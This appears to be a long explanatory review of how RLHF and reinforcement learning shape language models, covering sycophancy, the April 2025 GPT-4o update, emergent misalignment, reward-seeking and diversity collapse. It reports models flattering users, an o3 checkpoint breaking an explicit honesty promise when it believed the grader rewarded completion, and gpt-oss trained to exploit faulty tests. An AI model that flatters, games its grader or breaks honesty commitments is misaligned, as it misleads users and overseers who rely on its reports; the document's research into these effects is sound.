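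Because the measure averages log odds, a few corrections that annotators strongly prefer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 percent of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against a tenth that is exceptionally clear. The agreeing answer wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but its average log odds are −0.09, so the mean reward favors correction.

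Reward models don't fit annotators' preferences perfectly, and Shapira and colleagues bound the effect of this error. If every preference probability, true or predicted, lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the reward model's predictions are off by 0.02 on average, then the mean reward is guaranteed to be higher for agreement when annotators' average log odds of preferring it are above about 0.22.

This bias toward the user's view differs from a political or factual slant. Annotators could reward agreement both with a user who thinks a policy is a disaster and with one who thinks it is a triumph, so a dataset that gives both sides equal space can still train a reward model to score agreement highly.

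Annotators might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent annotators do, but they haven't tested this.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

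To see how often real rewards favor agreement, the researchers added user pressure to factual questions from datasets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it, then scored them with public reward models.

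The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar across datasets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. The researchers told the model which kind of response to write, so the score gaps may differ from those among responses it would write without that instruction.

They then applied best-of-N sampling to an instruction-tuned model. Larger values of N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favored agreement, and less sycophantic where it favored correction. The test's design nearly guarantees some of this effect, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. But they had measured the gaps on another model's responses, so the test shows that a gap can carry over from one model to another.

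RLHF can increase sycophancy overall even though most prompts favored correction. Suppose that 35 percent of prompts have a gap of +0.5 and the rest a gap of −0.5, and that the model initially agrees 20 percent of the time on all of them. Average agreement first falls to 19 percent at $\beta = 1$, then rises to 25 percent at $\beta = 0.25$ and approaches 35 percent as $\beta$ goes to zero. It can rise above its starting point because agreement on any prompt can increase by up to 80 points but decrease by only 20. In the experiments, a version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the instruction-tuned version. However, the researchers compared only one pair of models and didn't train policies with different rewards to isolate the cause.

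### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that keeps as much of the reward's effect as possible. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence to the usual RLHF optimum. That policy is itself the optimum for a modified reward, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from responses that endorse a false belief:

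$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, g(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

When reward depends only on agreement, the penalty $\lambda$ equals the gap of 0.5 at any $\beta$, and agreement stays at 20 percent. In the example with a few charming responses, the penalty is zero at $\beta = 1$, where agreement falls even without it. The penalty rises to 0.53 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.25 at $\beta = 0.25$. A penalty tuned at one strength of optimization could therefore be far too small at another.

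The correction controls how often the model agrees, but the reward still determines which kind of agreeing response it gives. At $\beta = 0.5$, over 95 percent of the remaining agreeing responses in that example would be the charming kind, compared with 5 percent at the start. The correction also leaves the original 20 percent agreement rate in place, since it is designed only to prevent an increase.

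Setting a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of resources and might not generalize, so the practical version uses one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. Developers need to know which prompts those are, because penalizing agreement on every prompt would teach the model to contradict users who are right. They also need an automatic detector of agreement, which is difficult to build when a user only implies a belief or a response goes along with it through framing. As with any other proxy, a policy trained against a faulty detector can learn to exploit its errors.

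Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with the correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. It is still unknown whether the minimal correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in the mix of rewards appears to have caused the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. These behaviors are sycophancy in the broad sense, and the covariance rule applies to them as much as to agreement with false beliefs. The problem was clear by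 April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable responses. These ratings resemble the conjectured case of annotators who share the user's mistake, because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer.

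The covariance rule explains how such a change can reverse a trend even if none of the individual signals changes. When the reward is a weighted sum of signals, the reward gap between flattering and plain answers is the same weighted sum of the gaps on each signal. In an invented example, flattering answers score 0.4 points lower than plain ones on the primary signal and 0.6 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have 10 percent of the weight, the combined gap is −0.30 and training makes flattery rarer. At 50 percent, the gap is +0.10 and training makes it more common. The sign changes at 40 percent, so developers who increased the weight gradually would see flattery keep declining until they crossed that point.

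Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tested the update liked it. But such user tests rely partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they share the weakness of the reward signal that OpenAI had just added. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response.

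OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much user ratings were to blame. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts and to let more users test models before release. In its later account, it added sycophancy tests to the release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when user tests look good.

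### Traits that spread beyond the rewarded behavior

The covariance rule treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one kind of response can change a trait on prompts that never appeared in training. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely.

Researchers first produced emergent misalignment with supervised fine-tuning, by training models on deliberately bad answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can also produce it. In the experiment, AI graders rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers in a narrow domain. Rewarding inaccurate answers led to significant misalignment in many domains, even though a numerical score carries far less information than a written example. The paper suggests that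 the reward may draw on a representation of misaligned behavior that the model already has.

After reinforcement learning, misalignment was substantially stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training. Supervised fine-tuning hadn't produced this difference. The paper's hypothesis is that initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses. This fits the factor $p(1-p)$, since a safety-trained model presumably produces fewer misaligned responses for the reward to strengthen, but the experiment didn't measure how often each model produced them before training.

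### Reward-seeking

A sycophantic answer may come from a habit of agreeing or from a guess that the grader will reward agreement. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs, including a reward model.

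A reward-seeking model is hard to recognize because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what developers want. The two then earn the same reward, so training does not select against reward-seeking. If the grader is flawed, a reward-seeking model can score higher than a well-intentioned one by anticipating the grader's judgments.

To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other, these preferences are swapped. They give both copies the same task and compare their behavior. They use fine-tuning rather than the simpler method of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or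 recognize the test.

They applied this to two checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
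| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, with more broken promises in the last column. Fine-tuning on either set of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more salient, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

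A broader test used harmless coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence specifically, rather than the model's general responsiveness to the documents.

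Training a model to cheat had an even clearer effect. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to exploit faulty tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

None of these runs was ordinary RLHF on a learned preference score, and a late o3 checkpoint had also had far more reinforcement learning than most chat models get from RLHF. The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a replication attempt on public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiable rewards, in which reward-seeking did not increase.

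### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

One explanation for such differences is the variety of the training tasks. Training reinforces a trick that works in only one environment just there, but it can reinforce the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards in every environment. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical post, explores this in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be before it dominates. Each tenfold reduction in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. In the toy model, a low starting probability therefore delays reward-seeking but doesn't rule it out.

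Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., December 3, 2026) develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who included coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several models and training pipelines. They aim to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

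Evolutionary biologists face a similar question about why traits spread in a population, and their standard tool, the Price equation, has almost the same form as the result of Shapira and colleagues. For the RLHF optimum, the total change in a trait's average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

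Here $e^{r/\beta}$ corresponds to an organism's number of offspring, and $Z$ to the population average. The Price equation also has a term for offspring that differ from their parents. The exact optimum has no such term, because it only reweights existing responses. In a real network, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others, so measuring a trait's covariance with reward on the training prompts can miss broader changes like those seen in emergent misalignment.

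## Loss of diversity in OLMo 3 and other post-trained models

Post-trained models give much less varied answers than the pretrained models they come from, even on tasks with many good answers. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, however, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. If five jokes about coffee are equally good, reward training should keep their proportions the same and only make the bad jokes rarer. The loss of diversity could begin before reward training, the rewards could be less equal than they seem, or training could fail to reach the optimum.

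### Diversity at each stage of OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints of its open model family OLMo 3 from every stage of post-training, so outsiders can look for the stage at which output diversity disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code, stories and contested value questions.

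The checkpoints belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RL-Zero models start reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. None of the reinforcement-learning stages uses a KL penalty.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses and removed any written reasoning, so the results concern final answers only. Their main measure uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. Semantic diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

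$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, sixteen unrelated answers score 16, and eight copies each of two unrelated answers score 2, with an average distance of 0.53. Another measure counts distinct word sequences, and a further one uses a classifier to judge whether answers contradict one another.

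This is the semantic diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's:

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Almost all of Think's diversity loss happened during SFT. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, so it raised diversity from 38 to 62 percent, and DPO then removed most of that gain. The RL-Zero models kept a median of 94 percent of their diversity, and at least 71 percent on every task.

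Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct at SFT to the data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider set of sources. The explanation is plausible, but the two SFT stages also had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety on this task but won only about half of its comparisons, presumably because none of its training rewards concerned stories. RL-Zero therefore doesn't show that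 a model can become a good writer without losing variety.

Think's diversity fell most on value questions (78 percent) and on TruthfulQA (79 percent), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Making the Think models answer without written reasoning lowered their accuracy on hard tasks and restored almost no diversity, so the loss isn't a side effect of reasoning before answering.

### Variety that came from mistakes

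A model's responses become less varied when it stops making mistakes, but that loss is not a problem. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all the responses and then among only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83 percent of the drop in diversity remained among the correct responses. The figure was 57 to 64 percent for mathematics and under 10 percent for HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

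The remaining narrowing reduces the benefit of voting, which means sampling several answers to a problem and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Think answered 93 percent correctly in one attempt and the pretrained model 56 percent. Voting over 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve, but diversity also matters when accuracy is equal. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without its written reasoning were each right about 49 percent of the time. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 points for the Think model.

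### An objective with one dominant answer

SFT explains much of the diversity loss in OLMo 3, but not the large drop at DPO. The DPO objective itself may explain the rest, since it has the same optimum as RLHF. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), the preprint of the ICLR 2026 paper mentioned earlier, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that at common settings this optimum puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response.

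GX-Chen and colleagues also argue that small differences in reward can make the optimum strongly favor one response. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, the optimum makes the higher-reward one $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$ times as likely as the other. With a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the factor is about $10^{43}$. Even at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, it is 148. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that annotators prefer the higher-reward response only 52.5 percent of the time. A learned reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so the rule about equal rewards does little to preserve diversity in ordinary RLHF.

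Verifiable rewards do produce exact ties, but the optimal policy then keeps the reference model's imbalance between the tied answers at any $\beta$. To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. Across a range of penalty coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that gave only one number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. This collapse goes further than the theory predicts. The optimal policy would have kept the original odds of 1 over 2, so the training process must have moved any run that settled on 2.

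Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), pays good responses for being rare. It picks the good response $z$ that is most likely under the reference and gives every other response above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all the good responses become equally likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response 100 times rarer than $z$ needs a bonus of only 0.46 points. With MARA, the model gave 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs of the number task.

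The results with a learned reward model were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and counted how many meaningfully distinct answers it gave. The original model averaged 4.0, ordinary training gave 3.9 to 4.0, and two versions of MARA gave 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. On the embedding measure, MARA did no better than ordinary training. Ordinary training had reduced variety very little in this test, so there was little loss for MARA to correct.

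### Raters who prefer typical text

The rewards for equally good responses may also differ in a systematic way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators prefer text that sounds familiar, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and more readily believe what is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the log probability of a response under a pretrained model. For a given prompt, their model of the learned reward is

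$$r(y) = u(y) + c + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $u(y)$ is the response's real usefulness, $c$ is noise that is the same for every response to the prompt and therefore cancels, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Dividing the last term by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The optimum already contains one factor of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so

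$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{u(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, and their probabilities become 78, 20 and 2 percent. The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature, and it grows as the KL penalty weakens.

To estimate the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, choosing pairs whose two responses had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated bias was $\alpha = 0.57$ when typicality was measured with the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was more probable in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the judgments for one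 of these datasets, so the tendency isn't limited to human raters. Typical text may also be clearer, in which case part of the measured bias would be a legitimate judgment of quality.

The fitted values refer to the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the total, so they must be divided by the response length before going into the exponent. For responses of 100 tokens, a fitted value of 0.57 gives $\alpha = 0.0057$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is then 1.11, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 12.4. An exponent of 1.11 can still matter for long responses. If one 100-token response is more probable than another by half a nat per token, its total lead is 50 nats, and the bias multiplies its odds by about 300.

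Typicality bias could therefore contribute to losses at DPO or during RLHF. It can't explain why Think lost 62 percent of its diversity at SFT, since that stage uses no comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also found that prompting can restore some of the variety. Their method, verbalized sampling, uses a prompt that requests several responses with a probability for each. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary request and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that inference-time changes alone can't solve the problem, but they tested only switching off written reasoning, which is a much weaker test than requesting several answers.

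The stated probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92 percent of the possible answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93 percent with GPT-4o. When the request also asked for probabilities, coverage was 94 percent with Llama and 87 percent with GPT-4o.

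### Drift toward the answer that is ahead

Even when rewards are equal, the way training updates the policy can favor one answer. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) shows this in a simulation with 300 possible responses. Two groups of 20 responses were correct and started out equally likely. With exact gradients the groups stayed equal, but with 8, 16 or 32 samples per update they drifted apart, usually faster with fewer samples. By chance, one group appears more often in a batch, so training reinforces it more, and it appears more often in the next batch too.

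In a larger set of 900 runs, some starting with groups of unequal size, 92 percent reached a point where one correct group was expected to appear less than once per batch. Only 2.6 percent of those recovered within the next 200 updates.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that once one answer is ahead, collapse doesn't require sampling noise. Under the logit equation from the earlier example with a mediocre response, the likelier of two equally good answers gains faster. The paper calls the resulting collapse inevitable, but it can be slow. If two correct answers start at 40 and 20 percent and a wrong one at 40 percent, then without a KL penalty the odds between the correct answers grow from 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1 by the time the error rate falls to 1 percent, and to about 23 to 1 by the time it falls to 0.1 percent. The odds change more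 slowly as errors disappear because both correct answers then score close to the average.

Drift can continue after the model stops making errors if the algorithm doesn't subtract a baseline from the reward. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. Every correct path earned a reward of 1 with no baseline, so each update reinforced whichever correct paths the model had just sampled. The model kept losing variety after it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training problems. A KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy. GRPO would make no reward-driven update once every response was correct, because every response in a group would have an advantage of zero.

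The RL-Zero models are the best check on how much drift matters in practice because they were trained with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. They kept 93 percent of their diversity on average, so drift was modest across most tasks at their scale and length of training. Drift can be large on a single task, however, as when the final reinforcement-learning stage of the Instruct line removed 37 percent of the original diversity on GSM8K.

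Li, Galhotra and Cardie try a different kind of remedy, aimed at drift. They store varied correct solutions from the starting model and retrain on a solution whenever the current policy has become less likely to produce it. On six mathematics benchmarks with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 45.4 percent with ordinary GRPO to 46.9 percent. Accuracy in a single attempt barely changed.

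### The direction of the KL penalty

Some researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is called reverse KL. It penalizes the policy relatively lightly for abandoning responses that the reference often gives, whereas forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, becomes very large when the policy abandons them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that reverse KL actively narrows the policy and that developers should use forward KL or a related divergence. In their experiments on mathematics and database queries, this outperformed GRPO whether the model had one attempt or several. Models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85 percent of the problems they had solved before.

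GX-Chen and colleagues disagree about the cause. The familiar contrast between the two directions comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated target that it can't match. A flexible model can match the target under either direction, so the shape of the target matters more. A forward-KL penalty also changes the target. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a constant $\Lambda$ that makes the probabilities sum to one, gives

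$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \Lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Two responses with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so forward KL does nothing for a rare correct answer either. The earlier example with responses A, B and C, which start at 70, 29 and 1 percent and have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, shows how the two optima differ:

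| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 23% | 14% | 62% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.25 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.25 | 6% | 4% | 91% |

The same $\beta$ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so we can't tell from the rows which is better. But forward KL clearly allows one response to dominate. Its advantage is in the tail, where A keeps 6 percent instead of almost nothing, which helps only if A is worth keeping.

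The method of Li, Zhou and colleagues also changes more than the KL direction. It applies forward KL only to prompts that the starting model already answers almost perfectly and removes the penalty from all the others. The model therefore trains on its own earlier correct answers, which could prevent forgetting even if the theory about KL directions is wrong. When Li, Galhotra and Cardie tested the method on their small Qwen model, it did slightly worse than GRPO, scoring 24.0 percent against 24.8 with one attempt and 45.1 against 45.4 with eight.

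OLMo 3 gives another reason to doubt that the direction of the KL divergence is the main cause of lost diversity. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence, from the training data to the model, which makes the model cover the range of that data. It still produced the largest single loss of diversity in the study. The training data came from two teacher models and covered only a narrow range.

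### Calibration

When a question has one right answer, variety across samples can reflect uncertainty, and a model that loses that variety may become overconfident. A model is calibrated if, for example, answers it assigns a 70 percent probability are right 70 percent of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between assigned probability and accuracy.

The best-known example is GPT-4, whose calibration error on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. The report doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the other stages, but typicality bias is one way a reward could cause such a change. If a calibrated model assigns two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, an exponent of 2 changes these to 84 and 16. The model would choose the same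 answer and be right just as often, but would be 14 points too confident.

A more recent result in the OLMo 3 study bears on whether agreement among a model's samples is a sign that it is right. On TruthfulQA, the most common of 16 sampled answers was correct less often than the single answer produced by always choosing the most likely token. This happened with every model, including the pretrained one, so post-training didn't create the problem. But a model whose answers have become less varied will repeat a misconception more consistently, which can look like confidence.

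### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default does less harm if users can get something else by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether training a model toward one side of a value question also weakens its ability to argue the other side on request, which they call steerability.

Each of their questions describes an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they fine-tuned one copy of a model toward each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then tested the models on new questions, with and without an instruction to follow a particular side.

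With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions early in the first pass through the data. At first they could still take either side on request, but they lost this steerability as training continued and eventually chose the trained side whatever the instruction. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. The loss extended to topics the training questions hadn't covered. It appeared later in free-form answers, and some models that no longer picked the other side's option on request could still argue for that side in their own words.

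Sampling drift can't have caused the loss of diversity in the RLHF runs, because Dierking and colleagues calculated the reward and penalty exactly over the two answers. The formula for the optimum doesn't predict it either, because the training prompts never included requests for the opposite side. As in emergent misalignment, the effect must have spread through the weights that all prompts share.

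A model that ignores such an instruction might be refusing, or might no longer know which answer it calls for. To find out which, the researchers described one side and asked the model only to identify the matching answer. The model's ability to do this declined at about the same rate as its steerability. On most questions where steering failed, the model couldn't identify the matching answer either. It recognized the answer but didn't give it in only a small share of cases.

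They then took Llama models that had lost nearly all of both abilities and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90 percent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This suggests that developers can keep a default without giving up steerability. It doesn't prove that lost recognition had caused the loss of steerability, since the two kinds of prompt were worded almost identically and practice on one may have carried over to the other.

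Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default itself. A developer chooses a target distribution $q$ over perspectives, and training adds a second KL penalty, with its own coefficient $\kappa$, for departing from it. If $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$ is the share of perspective $s$ at the ordinary optimum, the new share is

$$p(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\,\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; q(s)^{\,\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

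If ordinary RLHF would produce a 95 to 5 split and the target is 50 to 50, setting $\kappa = \beta$ gives about 81 to 19. Within each perspective, responses keep the proportions that RLHF would have given them. An AI judge rates the stance of each response, and training compares the average rating over many prompts with the target. In two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training with this method moved the mix of perspectives on one value closer to its target while raising the reward on another value. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also preserves steerability.

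## Behaviors added to or removed from the model before training

Most experiments that add or remove a behavior before reinforcement learning use verifiable rewards, because researchers can then use a simple rule to identify the behavior and count how often a model produces it. A learned reward model gives every response a graded score, while a verifiable reward is often 0 for anything short of full success.

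### Planting and suppressing a response

The most direct test is in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, an August 2026 paper by Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues. They rewarded models for producing a film quote that compares life to a box of chocolates. Before this reinforcement learning, they made two altered copies of each model. They planted the quote in one copy by fine-tuning it on film quotes, a fifth of which were the target. They suppressed it in the other by reversing the usual training objective, which pushed the quote's probability to nearly zero.

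They then trained all the copies with an all-or-nothing reward. A response earned nothing unless it contained the whole quote, and lost some of its reward for extra text. The researchers estimated how often each model produced the quote from 10,000 samples, before and after training:

| Model | Quote planted | Unaltered | Quote suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
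| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Qwen3-8B, the largest model, learned the quote perfectly when it was planted before training, but didn't learn it at all otherwise. The model was clearly able to write the sentence, but the unaltered version never did so during training and so never earned a reward.

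The chance that at least one of $n$ samples succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the starting probability. With 8 samples, this is 25 percent for the unaltered Qwen2-7B and 4 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. When every sample fails, training has no success to reinforce. Each success makes the next one more likely, so progress can be slow at first and then sudden. Qwen2-7B made almost no progress for about 40 steps, then quickly learned the quote. Qwen3-1.7B had reached only 10 percent when training ended, though a longer run or larger batches might have raised this.

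If 10,000 samples contain no success, the measured rate is 0 percent, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent.

### Credit for partial success

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is $67 + 51 - 1 = 117$.

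One reward gave 1 for the answer 117 and 0 for anything else. The other also gave credit for steps toward the answer, using a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge. Setting up the algebra correctly earned 0.05, relating $x$ to $y$ another 0.05, applying the limits 0.10, counting the pairs in one case 0.15, and subtracting the pair counted twice 0.25. Later steps earned more so that the policy would gain by continuing instead of stopping halfway. The answer 118, which comes from forgetting the subtraction, earned 0.6. These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over 128 samples:

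| Stage | Solution planted | Unaltered | Solution suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After the all-or-nothing reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After step-by-step credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

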